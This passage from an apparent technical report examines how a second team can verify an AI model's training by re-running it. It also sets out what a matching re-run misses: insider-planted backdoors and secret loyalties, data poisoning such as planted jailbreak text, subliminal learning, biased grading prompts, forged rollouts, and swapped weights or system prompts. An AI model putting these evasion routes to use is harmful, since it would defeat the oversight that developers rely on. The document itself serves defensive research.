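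Later studies found the same in language models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition fell into two clusters depending on the seed, one that could extend the skill to longer numbers and one that did so poorly. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was consistent except in two runs, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

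Chang, Kuo and colleagues also compared the effect of the seed with that of the data. They extended their test of compliance with harmful requests to 150 models, built from 25 pretraining datasets with three seeds each:

| What the two models shared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

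A new seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also replacing the whole dataset lowered it by only another 0.032. This is a problem for a second team that hopes to recognise undeclared data from a model's answers, because a legitimate change of seed had a much larger effect.

Larger models may agree better, at least on common text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models gave to each possible next token. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities from two models, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

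KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) · log( p(s) / q(s) )

where the sum covers every possible token *s*. It is zero if the models agree exactly. The researchers used five seeds at each of the sizes in *PolyPythias*. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, the models became less alike even though each was getting better at predicting text. After that the larger models slowly grew more alike again, while the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started. On rare tokens, models ended training further apart than they began. That matters here because an insider would probably choose a rare trigger, and honest models also differ most on rare text.

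### What a difference in scores can show

Suppose a test has a seed standard deviation of 0.6 points, as Natural Questions did for the seven-billion-parameter models. The scores of the original model and the retrained one both vary by this amount, so the standard deviation of the difference between them is

√(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85 points

If the scores follow a bell curve, two honestly trained models will differ by at most 1.96 × 0.85 ≈ 1.7 points in 95% of cases.

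If an insider plants a behaviour that appears on one prompt in a million, it lowers the average score by at most 0.0001 points, even if it turns a right answer into a wrong one every time. The range of scores among honest training runs is about 17,000 times larger. A test with 10,000 questions would have only a 1% chance of containing such a prompt.

Training more models narrows the range somewhat. If the second team trains *n* models and compares their average score with the original's, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.6 × √(1 + 1/*n*). The extra models also let the team estimate the noise, which it can't do from one model. An estimate from only a few models is unreliable, however, so the team has to allow a wider range:

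| Models the second team trains | Honest range if the noise is already known | Honest range if the team estimates the noise as 0.6 points from its own models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.7 points | no estimate possible |
| 3 | ±1.4 | ±3.0 |
| 5 | ±1.3 | ±1.8 |
| 10 | ±1.2 | ±1.4 |
| No limit | ±1.2 | ±1.2 |

The range can't fall below about 1.2 points, because the original team delivered only one model and its score also depended on chance.

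The range would keep shrinking if both teams could keep training more models. *What Broke & Why* calculates that, with a standard deviation of five points, each side needs 16 seeds to establish a difference of five points, 44 for three points and about 99 for two. These numbers fit the usual formula, *n* ≈ 15.7 × (σ/*d*)², where σ is the standard deviation and *d* the difference. With σ = 0.6 and *d* = 0.0001, each side would have to train about 565 million models.

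More retrainings help to find broad differences. In the experiments by Chang, Kuo and colleagues, a single model's average rate of compliance with harmful requests typically lay 3.44 points from its dataset's average, about as much as the datasets differed from each other. When the researchers judged which of two datasets led to more compliance using one model from each, they were wrong 23.4% of the time. With three pretraining runs per dataset, the typical error fell to 1.99 points.

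Relying on the bell curve may also make the team too confident. Two of the ten largest models in *PolyPythias* had sudden jumps in loss during training and ended with unusually poor scores, although nobody had tampered with them. If the original model came from such a run, the second team could easily mistake bad luck for a false declaration.

### Comparing loss and benchmark scores

Loss on held-out text varies little between seeds. For models with 300 million parameters, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a standard deviation of about 0.008 across five seeds. *Straight to Zero* (2025) also trained five copies of a small model and found little variation, except at high learning rates, where the loss sometimes jumped. If a retrained model's loss falls well outside the usual variation between seeds, that is good evidence that the original team used a different amount of training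 or a different kind of text.

But a matching loss gives little information about which documents the original team used. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of three independent samples of text from the same source, and the standard deviation of the loss was at most about 0.003. A team could therefore replace its declared documents with others from the same source and hardly change the loss.

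Comparing the two runs' whole loss curves adds little to comparing their final losses, since an insider may have invented the original run's logged curve. The second team can measure the delivered model's loss itself, but it can check earlier points on the logged curve only if the original team kept checkpoints.

Benchmarks cover more kinds of behaviour than loss, but they are noisier. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied most between these runs also tended to vary most between the last few checkpoints of a single run. In the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models, ARC-Challenge scores moved over a range of 1.7 points. A second team that can retrain the model only once could use its late checkpoints to choose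 less noisy benchmarks, though they would not show exactly how much scores vary between seeds.

The comparison can also use the probabilities the models assign to their answers instead of counting right and wrong ones. Madaan and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to its chosen answer varied much less between seeds than its accuracy did. On ARC-Challenge, the variation relative to the average was about eight times smaller. Even if the 1.7-point range shrank eightfold, it would still be 2,000 times larger than the effect of the one-in-a-million trigger.

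### Comparing answers to chosen prompts

Models with nearly the same average score can still disagree on particular answers. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and fairly small language model, five times, each with a different random seed. On a set of yes/no questions, all five models had nearly the same accuracy, about 85%, but pairs of them disagreed on about 5% of the questions on average.

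A retrained model is most useful when the second team already suspects something specific. If the team thinks the original model favours a particular company, for example, it can ask both models the same questions about that company and its rivals. Testing the original alone might reveal a preference without showing where it came from. If the retrained model has the same preference, it probably came from the declared data. D'Amour and colleagues similarly distinguish defects that come from the data, which should appear in every identically trained model, from underspecification, which makes the models differ. A strong preference found only in the original could be due to chance or tampering, and more retrainings would show how often chance produces it.

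If the original model and 19 retrained models were all trained honestly, the original has a one in 20 chance of showing the strongest preference. Ranking first is therefore reasonable evidence that the original was not trained honestly, provided the team chose a single question in advance. But if the team tries 10,000 questions, it should expect even an honestly trained original to rank first on about 500 of them by chance.

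Searching for an unknown trigger is much harder. The second team would need about three million random prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears on one prompt in a million. If two honestly trained models disagree on 5% of those prompts, the team would get about 150,000 disagreements, of which about three would come from the trigger. If the trigger is a secret password, random prompts will almost certainly never contain it.

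Comparing the full probabilities has a similar limitation. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measured the divergence between models from *PolyPythias*, and the two runs with jumps in their loss stood out clearly, but the problems in those runs had also lowered their ordinary test scores. A model that behaves normally except when given a rare trigger would not stand out unless the comparison text contained that trigger.

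A model's answers to many prompts can identify its pretraining run more reliably than they can identify its training data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues tried to match models after safety training by which prompts they refused. With 3,211 prompts, they found another model from the same pretraining run in all 75 cases, and 50 random prompts were enough 98% of the time. When no reference model came from the same pretraining run, they identified the dataset in only 24 of 50 cases. Guessing would have succeeded one time in 25, so the second team could use a match as weak evidence that the original model was trained on the declared data. A few added documents would be far harder to recognise than a different dataset.

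### Comparing what happens inside the models

The second team could also compare the internal values that the two models compute as they process text. It can't match them number by number, because two networks can do the same calculation with their units in a different order. Researchers often use a probe instead, which is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the text from a model's internal values.

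Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven such properties, including parts of speech, names and sentiment. The results were similar across seeds, which suggests the models had learned much the same information about language. But a probe detects only the property its designer chose, so similar results for grammar and sentiment would not rule out a secret loyalty in one of the models.

More flexible comparisons can find agreement too easily. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tested whether the internal values of 410-million-parameter models with five different seeds matched the steps of a proposed algorithm. When the mappings between values and steps were flexible enough, it found a perfect match in most cases. A second team using similar mappings to compare two models would first have to show that the mappings fail to match models that really differ.

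Statistics of the weights can show that a run went wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked measures such as the size and spread of the weights during training. The two unusual runs departed from the normal sequence long before their test scores fell. However, this analysis needed checkpoints from across the run, which the second team may not have. The method could also miss a small planted behaviour, which need not cause the general instability it detected.

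### Deploying the retrained model

A company could deploy the second team's model and discard the original, just as someone who distrusts a prebuilt program can install a copy rebuilt from source. The second team would not need to find the tampering or show that the two models are similar. If an insider trained the original on undeclared documents or edited its weights, the new model would not contain those changes. Full retraining on ordinary software can therefore remove a backdoor that only one input in a million triggers, which comparing the two models would almost certainly miss.

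This check works only if the second team trains every stage itself. If it starts from the original team's base checkpoint, it inherits whatever the insider put there. Poisoned documents in the declared data or tampering in shared training software would also affect both models, and using a new seed probably wouldn't prevent that.

If everyone knows that the company will replace the original model with the second team's, an insider will try to corrupt the second team instead. The company could have both teams seal their finished models and then pick one to deploy by a public random draw. An insider who can corrupt only one team would then have a 50% chance of success. Deploying whichever model scores higher would be less safe, because an insider could try to raise the corrupted model's score.

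Besides paying for the second run, the company would have to repeat its safety tests, since the new model may have different weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues compared 91 ways of getting past a model's refusals. When two models were pretrained separately on the same data, the same method worked best on both in only 27% of pairs. They conclude that a new pretraining run may need its own adversarial testing, even if the data has not changed.

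## Re-running only the post-training stages

A company can build many products on one base model, and it doesn't have to repeat pretraining each time it wants to check one of them. Once someone has verified the base model's training history, a second team can confirm that the base checkpoint's hash still matches the verified one, then re-run only the post-training. Post-training affects which requests a model refuses and whose instructions it follows, so it is an obvious place to plant a secret loyalty.

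### The stages to repeat

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, went through the usual post-training sequence, starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example answers much as it trained on text in pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the developers ran this stage twice at different learning rates and merged the two results. A second team has to repeat the merge too, because an insider could substitute altered weights at that step.

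Next came preference training. Each example contains a prompt, a better answer *y*⁺ and a worse answer *y*⁻. Olmo 3 used direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

−log σ( β · [ log( p(y⁺)/q(y⁺) ) − log( p(y⁻)/q(y⁻) ) ] )

Here *p* is the current model's probability of writing an answer, and *q* is a frozen reference copy's probability of writing the same answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the better answers, relative to the frozen copy. A replay therefore needs the hash of that copy as well.

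In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model generates its own training text. With the settings in *QaRL* (2026), for example, it writes eight answers of up to 16,384 tokens each to every one of 512 prompts. After training on these 4,096 answers, called rollouts, the updated model writes the next batch.

### Post-training's share of the computation

Post-training used to take almost no computation compared with pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 5,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) out of 2.788 million, or 0.2%. The share can now be much larger. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, published the hours for every stage of Olmo 3. These are the figures for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, which reasons at length before it answers:

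| Stage | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,050,287 | 86.3% |
| Mid-training and long-context training | 52,555 | 4.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18,070 | 1.5% |
| Preference training | 661 | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning: generating rollouts | 68,500 | 5.6% |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the weights | 27,400 | 2.3% |

The last four rows add up to 9.4%. For the Instruct version, which answers more directly, post-training took only 2.2%.

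A company that starts from an existing base model may use most of its computation for post-training. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), an announcement by the programming software company Cursor, reports using 20 times more reinforcement learning than the previous version, on the same base model. Cursor also says that post-training took more computation than pretraining the base model. For Composer 2.5, which starts from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the computation went into additional training and reinforcement learning. These are Cursor's own figures, and "additional training" may include work that resembles pretraining.

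Research on small models also suggests that the share will grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated that the best share of a fixed budget to give reinforcement learning rather than pretraining rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Nearby splits worked almost as well, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. Morrison and colleagues expect further growth because models are writing longer chains of reasoning and using more tools. They add that developers hardly ever publish these figures, so outsiders don't know the share for most leading models.

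Part of the increase occurs because reinforcement learning uses the hardware inefficiently. Epoch AI, a research organisation, assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, the 7.9% of the Think model's GPU-hours spent on reinforcement learning would be about 4% of the arithmetic. *Thomson* (2026) reports a similar pattern for its small model, with utilisation of 85% in continued pretraining but 35% and 56% in two stages of reinforcement learning. Because a second team pays for GPU-hours, their share is a better guide to its costs than the share of arithmetic.

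The second team also doesn't have to search for the right settings, so it repeats only the final runs. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers ran each post-training stage several times because theory gives little guidance on the best settings. Morrison and colleagues found that such experiments took over 91% of the computation in every post-training stage. The original team should still register these experiments, as in pretraining.

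### The chain of trust

Repeating post-training can't make the final model more trustworthy than its base. Jia and colleagues included a rule for this in proof-of-learning. They were worried about a thief who trains a stolen model for a few more steps and claims that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. Any run that starts from existing weights therefore needs a proof for those weights too, and so on back to a random start. With one earlier stage, the rule is

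V(final model) = V(post-training) × V(base)

where V is the probability that the verifier accepts the proof. Each further stage adds a factor.

The same multiplication applies to the second team's confidence that nobody tampered with a model. Suppose the team is 90% confident in the base model after spot-checking its pretraining, and 99% confident in the post-training after replaying it. Its confidence in the final model is then 0.90 × 0.99, or 89.1%. More work on the post-training could raise this to 90% at most, whereas halving the doubt about the base model would raise it to 94%. Multiplying assumes that tampering in one stage is unrelated to tampering in the other, but a single insider might do both. That hardly matters in this example, because the combined confidence is between 89% and 90% however the two are related.

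Small doubts about each stage add up as the number of stages grows. The Think model went through six stages, counting mid-training and long-context training separately. If a second team were 95% confident in each stage, and its doubts were independent, it would be only 74% confident in the final model.

The chain also lets a company reuse an expensive check. Jia and colleagues' verifier keeps a list of the proofs it has accepted, so when another model uses the same base, the verifier can look up the base's proof instead of checking it again. One check of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base would cover that base for the Think and Instruct versions and for anything the developers build on it later.

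### Why reinforcement learning is harder to repeat

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training are the easier stages to re-run because all the training text exists before the run begins. The original team can seal the text, set its order with an agreed seed, and let the second team replay the steps as in pretraining. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps of this kind exactly. The people who supplied preference labels might choose differently a second time, but a replay uses their recorded labels.

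In reinforcement learning, each batch of text depends on the model that the previous updates produced. The model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so a replay needs the same random numbers. Even then, a rounding difference can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens. *LLM-42* found that such switches are rare at any one token, but that the rest of the text diverges after the first switch. Rollouts for the Olmo 3 Think models averaged over 10,000 tokens. If a replay picked the same token 99.99% of the time, only about 37% of 10,000-token rollouts would match from beginning to end. The others might earn different scores, which would change the update and therefore the model that generates the next batch.

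A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when random sampling is switched off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters always chose the most probable token, yet gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts.

Another difference arises because separate programs generate the rollouts and train on them. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the training program adds numbers at high precision in batches of fixed shape. The generating program often uses lower precision, and the order of its sums in attention depends on what else is in the batch. The same weights therefore give two slightly different sets of probabilities, so the model learns from text that was effectively written by a slightly different model. Some training methods correct for this using the ratio of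 each token's two probabilities. To replay those methods, the second team needs a record of the generating program's probabilities.

Timing also affects the result, because large runs generate rollouts and train on them in parallel. In Olmo 3's runs, the generating chips received new weights partway through rollouts, so the beginning and end of one rollout could come from different versions of the model. The second team can't reproduce those versions from a seed, because they depend on when each chip finished its work.

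Rollouts may also depend on things outside the model that can change between runs, such as search results, websites, and human raters' scores. In *Thomson*, a language model graded the answers, and the developers set aside 32 chips for it throughout each stage of reinforcement learning. Such a grader has the same problems with rounding and sampling as the model it grades.

### Recording the rollouts and replaying the updates

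The second team can avoid most of these difficulties by treating the rollouts as recorded data:

1. During training, the original team seals every rollout and its reward.
2. The second team replays the weight updates exactly, using the recorded rollouts and rewards.
3. Separately, it tests whether the recorded model plausibly wrote those rollouts, and whether the rewards are right.

For each rollout, the record must include the prompt, the tokens, the random seed, the version of the weights that produced each token, the generating program's probabilities, any tool results, and the reward. It must also include the order in which the training program used the rollouts. The replay no longer depends on timing once the order and weight versions are recorded.

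Storing the tokens and their probabilities takes little space. The training program for the 32-billion-parameter Think model processed about 18.7 billion tokens. At four bytes for each token and four for its probability, the data would fill about 150 GB, less than half the size of one full checkpoint at 12 bytes per parameter.

Replaying the updates also takes far fewer GPU-hours than repeating the whole stage. Morrison and colleagues report that the chips that updated Olmo 3's weights spent about 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. Without the waiting, the 27,400 GPU-hours would fall to roughly 6,900. Adding supervised fine-tuning and preference training would bring the total to about 26,000 GPU-hours, or 2.1% of the computation for the whole model, before any slowdown from deterministic software.

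Replaying only the updates would offer little protection against an insider who can write the logs. The insider could write answers that favour their principal, record them as high-scoring rollouts, and train the model on them, and the replay would still match bit for bit.

How to check a reward depends on its source. If a program marked mathematics answers or tested code, the second team can re-run it. If humans scored the answers, the team can ask new people to rate a sample and measure how often their ratings match the originals. If a grading model gave the score, the team can test the grader's output the same way it tests the rollouts. It can't replay a website's response, and the logged copy may be false. Recording equipment on the network, outside the insider's control, could keep a second copy. A trusted execution environment, like the one in AFTune, might do something similar for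 the rollouts.

### Testing who wrote the rollouts

Karvonen and colleagues developed a suitable test for a different purpose. They wanted to find out whether a company that runs a model for its customers really uses the model and settings it advertises. Most generating programs choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

ℓᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, gᵢ is a random number that the seed determines, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The verifier runs the recorded text through its own copy of the model and calculates these totals at every position. It then measures how far the recorded token's total falls below the highest one. If the verifier would have chosen the same token, the gap is zero.

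Suppose the original program calculated a score of 2.50 for "yes" and 2.51 for "no", so it wrote "no". The verifier's chip rounds differently and gets 2.52 for "yes" and 2.51 for "no". The recorded word is now 0.01 below the verifier's top score, which is probably harmless. If an insider had instead inserted a company's name that scored −3, the gap would be 5.52. Because the verifier calculates each word's score from the recorded text before it, one disagreement doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

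The researchers tried this on three models, with about a million tokens from each of nine setups per model. More than 98% of the tokens matched, and where they differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. For the two simpler models, each with eight billion parameters, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed or weights rounded to four bits. It typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, which stored some of the model's intermediate values in eight bits.

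The test performed worst on a mixture-of-experts model. When the honest comparison data came from several types of chip, the average gap could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. It also missed a fault that chose randomly between the two most likely tokens at 1% of positions. Both became detectable within a few thousand tokens when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the original. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps also helped.

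An insider's forgery might resemble that fault, with a few altered words in otherwise genuine text, so the second team should examine the largest gaps as well as the average. The experiments did not include deliberately forged rollouts or a model that changes from step to step. A single reinforcement learning update usually changes the weights very little, so consecutive versions of the model would probably write almost the same text. The test may show that a rollout came from roughly the right model without identifying the exact version.

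An insider who can choose the seeds could generate 1,000 answers to each prompt, keep the one that suits them, and record its seed. The chosen rollouts could pass the test because they are genuine. It would be safer to calculate each seed from the prompt, the step number and a number that the second team supplies. The original team should also record the rollouts it discards and its rule for discarding them.

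Karvonen and colleagues also propose a faster test that compares compressed copies of the model's internal values. It can detect four-bit rounding from only two tokens, but it can't show who wrote the text. An insider could write anything, run it through the correct model and record the genuine internal values. The researchers note that all methods of this type share this weakness.

The second team also has to copy exactly how the original program used its random numbers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of programs that skip the random draw when a filter leaves only one possible token. If the second team's program makes the draw anyway, its later random numbers won't match the original's. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them, causes a similar problem, so the second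 team has to follow the same procedure.

Checking a rollout takes less time than generating it, because the model can process all the recorded tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues cite a three- to fivefold speedup. At that speed, checking every rollout for the 32-billion-parameter Think model would take about 14,000 to 23,000 GPU-hours, and checking a random 5% would take about 700 to 1,100.

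### Making rollouts repeat exactly

A second team could replace this statistical test with an exact one if the generating program always gave the same result. That requires batch invariance, which DeepSeek built into its kernels so that a token's result doesn't depend on the rest of its batch. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) defines this property only for fixed hardware and software, so it doesn't help an auditor with different chips.

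Batch invariance reduced speed by a third or more for Thinking Machines Lab and SGLang, and other methods aim for a smaller slowdown. *LLM-42* avoids some of the slowdown by generating text with ordinary fast kernels and checking it afterwards. If the check gives a different token, the program goes back to that point and continues from there. The overhead depends on how much of the text has to be repeatable, so the method saves less time in a training run where the second team might check any rollout. *DeepSeek-V4* uses a pair of kernels for generation and describes the remaining slowdown as negligible. *Detent* keeps existing batch-invariant kernels but stops the software from switching between them when the batch changes, and claims close to normal speed.

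*Detent* lists projects for making the generating and training programs agree exactly, including Miles, VeXact and TBIK. These projects would also help a second team check rollouts. When the team replays an update, the training program already calculates the probability of every recorded token. If the same version of the weights generated the rollout, those probabilities should equal the recorded ones exactly, and the seed should reproduce the recorded tokens exactly. The team could then check every rollout in the segments it replays with very little extra work. In an asynchronous run, where older weights may have generated the rollout, the team would have to recalculate the probabilities with those weights.

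Some developers may decide that exact agreement between the two programs is too slow. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* argues that it would give up the speed gained from low-precision numbers and flexible batching, and proposes that developers instead limit how far the programs may differ and monitor whether they stay within those limits. A second team would then still need a statistical test, and an insider could hide small changes within the limits.

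### Influence divided between the stages

A company that builds on someone else's base model may be unable to rule out a loyalty the model already had. Cursor can check that its copy of Kimi K2.5 has the same hash as Moonshot's release, but the hash can't show how Moonshot trained the model. Even if a second team replayed all the training that Cursor added, the team could not be more confident in the result than it was in Moonshot.

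Verifying the base model's history solves this only if the tampering was undeclared. An insider could also split the influence between the declared data of two stages, so that neither part looks harmful alone. Suppose the pretraining data contains several hundred stories about Juno, a fictional AI assistant who quietly steers customers towards one company. A reviewer might dismiss them as harmless fiction. The post-training data then teaches the model that its name is Juno and never mentions the company. The finished model might act like the Juno in the stories and favour the company. It is uncertain whether this particular attack would work, but re-running both stages would reproduce the original results and so would not reveal it.

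A verified base model has a known origin, but it can still have harmful tendencies. Reviewers who look only at the post-training data would miss an attack split across training stages, so somebody has to consider the data from all stages together. The second team could also give the original base model different post-training, and apply the original post-training to a different base model. If only the original combination favours a particular company, the two stages may be jointly causing the bias. However, the team would need to suspect bias towards that company beforehand, and repeat the experiment often enough to rule out ordinary variation between runs.

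## What a matching re-run leaves unproved

If the second team replays every step of every stage, every hash matches, and the seed produces the recorded starting weights, then the declared inputs are enough to produce the delivered model. An insider may still have hidden a backdoor or a secret loyalty in those inputs or in software that both teams ran. The insider could also give users a different model from the one the second team checked.

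### Harmful documents in the declared data

In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the text let users bypass the model's safety restrictions. An exact replay of R1's training would have matched the original run, because the planted text was part of the training data.

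Xia and colleagues included this kind of case as a control in their simulated audits. In the main comparison, each audit sampled ten steps from a 200-step run. The audits caught providers that had trained on undeclared data at ten steps about 40% of the time, but never caught those that had declared their poisoned data in advance, however many steps it affected. The simulation doesn't count declared data as a violation, so the zero detection rate illustrates the limit of replay but is not an empirical finding.

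Finding such documents requires a data audit, in which people and automated filters search the declared data. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate a filter would have to be. They assume a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents of about 1,150 tokens each, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text lets through one poisoned document in 1,000, so the attacker would have to plant about 250,000 documents, only 0.00029% of the data. If the filter catches 99%, about 25,000 documents are enough.

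This assumes that the filter never flags harmless text. If it wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000, it would flag about 87 million documents of that length. Even with 250,000 poisoned documents in the data, only about one flagged document in 350 would be poisoned.

The calculation also understates the risk from insiders. An outsider has to plant documents and hope that some get through, but an insider with access to the filter can test drafts and add only those that pass. Then 250 documents may be enough, however accurate the filter is on average.

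An insider might also replace the filter with a worse one. Re-execution helps here if the original team declares the raw data and the filter as well as the filtered dataset. The second team can then run the filter again and see whether anyone added documents afterwards or used a different filter. But this doesn't show whether the declared filter is any good. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples to see whether the filter removes them.

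### Synthetic data from a compromised model

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. If the model that wrote the text has a hidden trait, the new model may acquire it even though the text never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

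1. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. The researchers delete any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a student, which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. Then they ask it to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers that it loves cats. In Nief and colleagues' version, which used wolves, a seven-billion-parameter model mentioned them in 8.9% of its answers before this training and in up to 50.4% afterwards.

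Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when teacher and student came from different base models. Their explanation is that when both start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's output moves the student's weights in a direction similar to the one the teacher's weights took. Banerjee and Aarne therefore advise developers to be especially careful with data from the model they are training.

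A shared base now looks helpful but not essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group. With small Pythia models, this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student had the same base, and in 19% when both the starting weights and the data order differed. In those runs, the animal's probability typically rose by 35.3 percentage points with the same base and by 0.8 points without it.

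A different base model gave less protection when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token. In this method, the student can write all the text while the teacher only scores it, so an auditor who reads the text sees nothing from the teacher. The training record therefore has to include the teacher's hash.

It is unclear how much of a threat subliminal learning is in practice. Nief and colleagues consider it fragile, since in their tests it mostly disappeared if the student's opening instructions changed between training and testing, or if they trained all the weights instead of a small added set. But Tang and colleagues observed it when training all the weights of a small model. Most of these experiments concern a model's favourite animal, and a loyalty that requires judgement may be harder to pass on. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studies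 the transfer of misaligned behaviour through harmless-looking data.

Reading the data would be a poor defence even if someone had the time. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. In the Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, although in another family only 5% to 36% did. Part of the signal was therefore spread over the whole dataset, and no single list would have looked suspicious. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an earlier attack that passed biases between model families through a dataset of concise answers. None of the defences the attack's developers tried reliably detected those biases. Banerjee and Aarne add that a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers had told it exactly how the attack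 worked.

A better check is to trace where the data came from. The original team can record which model wrote each document. The second team can then test samples against that model, as it would test rollouts, and examine how the model was trained. Testing only the model's behavior may not be enough. When Tang and colleagues rewrote a teacher model's training documents in the first person, the teacher's preference became stronger but it passed on less of it. Replay can't distinguish an honest teacher from a compromised one, but an exact match rules out extra synthetic text that the original team didn't list.

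### Code, reward models and grading instructions

An insider can also put the bias in the declared code. For example, the data loader might repeat every document that praises a certain company ten times. The prompt for a grading model might include an instruction to prefer answers that recommend the company's products. An exact replay uses the same code and instructions, so it ends at the same weights.

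The remedy is code review by people who do not answer to whoever wrote the code. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve every change to a data filter and that a tamper-proof log record it. The same rule would suit training code and grading instructions. Replay makes these reviews more useful, because without it an insider could show reviewers a clean version and run a different one.

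A reward model, the network that scores answers in some reinforcement learning, is harder to review because nobody can read its weights. It needs its own training record and its own re-run. The second team can also have a separately trained reward model score the recorded answers and look for systematic differences. Suppose the two models' scores normally differ by about 0.5 points in either direction, and the suspect model adds 0.05 points to answers that favour one company. The bias is too small to detect in a single answer, but averaged over 1,600 such answers, the ordinary differences shrink to about 0.0125 points, a quarter of the bias. The team would first have to think of grouping together the answers that favour that company.

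### Software and chips that both teams share

If someone has tampered with a training framework, driver or type of chip that both teams use, the second team may reproduce the effect of the tampering, as it would with Thompson's compiler.

The attacker's hidden change must still be present on both teams' machines and act the same way each time, or the hashes will differ. The second team can make such a change harder to hide by getting the same software versions directly from their publishers instead of copying the original team's installation. An insider who altered only the original cluster would then cause a mismatch, but tampering by a publisher or chip maker would remain hidden.

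Checking for that requires a separate toolchain, meaning software and chips from other suppliers. Ordinary 16-bit training won't match exactly across toolchains. When Xia and colleagues multiplied large matrices on a graphics chip and on an ordinary processor, between 0.042% and 0.195% of the results differed. When they used whole numbers, all 16.8 million results agreed.

Whole numbers also allow a quick test known as Freivalds' check. To test whether C is really the product of matrices A and B, the second team chooses a random column *r* of zeros and ones and checks whether

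A(B*r*) = C*r*

Checking whether C is the product of A and B with random columns takes much less work than multiplying A by B, because each multiplication involves only one column. If a single number in C is wrong, each random column has a 50% chance of exposing it, so eight columns together have a 1 in 256 chance of missing it. Xia and colleagues used eight columns on matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, and caught an altered number in all 12 trials. The check took 50 milliseconds, and repeating the multiplication with the fastest exact method they reported took 3.7 times as long.

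Most of OPEN-1B's large matrix products use whole numbers, so a small, independently written program could check them this way on another make of processor. That check would not show that the framework had multiplied the right matrices. To show that, someone has to repeat the whole step with separate software, either exactly, using an independent version of a library such as RepOps, or within a tolerance, which leaves some room for tampering.

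### From the verified model to the one in service

An insider can leave the training run alone and replace the model afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne are more worried about such swaps than about other direct changes to the weights. To detect a swap, the company can compare the hash of the deployed model's weights with the hash of the final weights in the sealed record.

The files on the servers often differ from the final checkpoint, because developers may round the weights or divide them among chips. The second team has to repeat these conversions and publish the hashes of the resulting files. The servers can then hash the files they load and refuse any that don't match. The published hashes should also cover any added weights the servers load and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker could swap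 the system prompt for one that contains a backdoor's trigger.

They also recommend that several people authorise each deployment, that someone independently confirm the match, and that a log record who approved the model and which tests it passed. Hash checks should continue while the model is in use, because an insider could swap the weights later.

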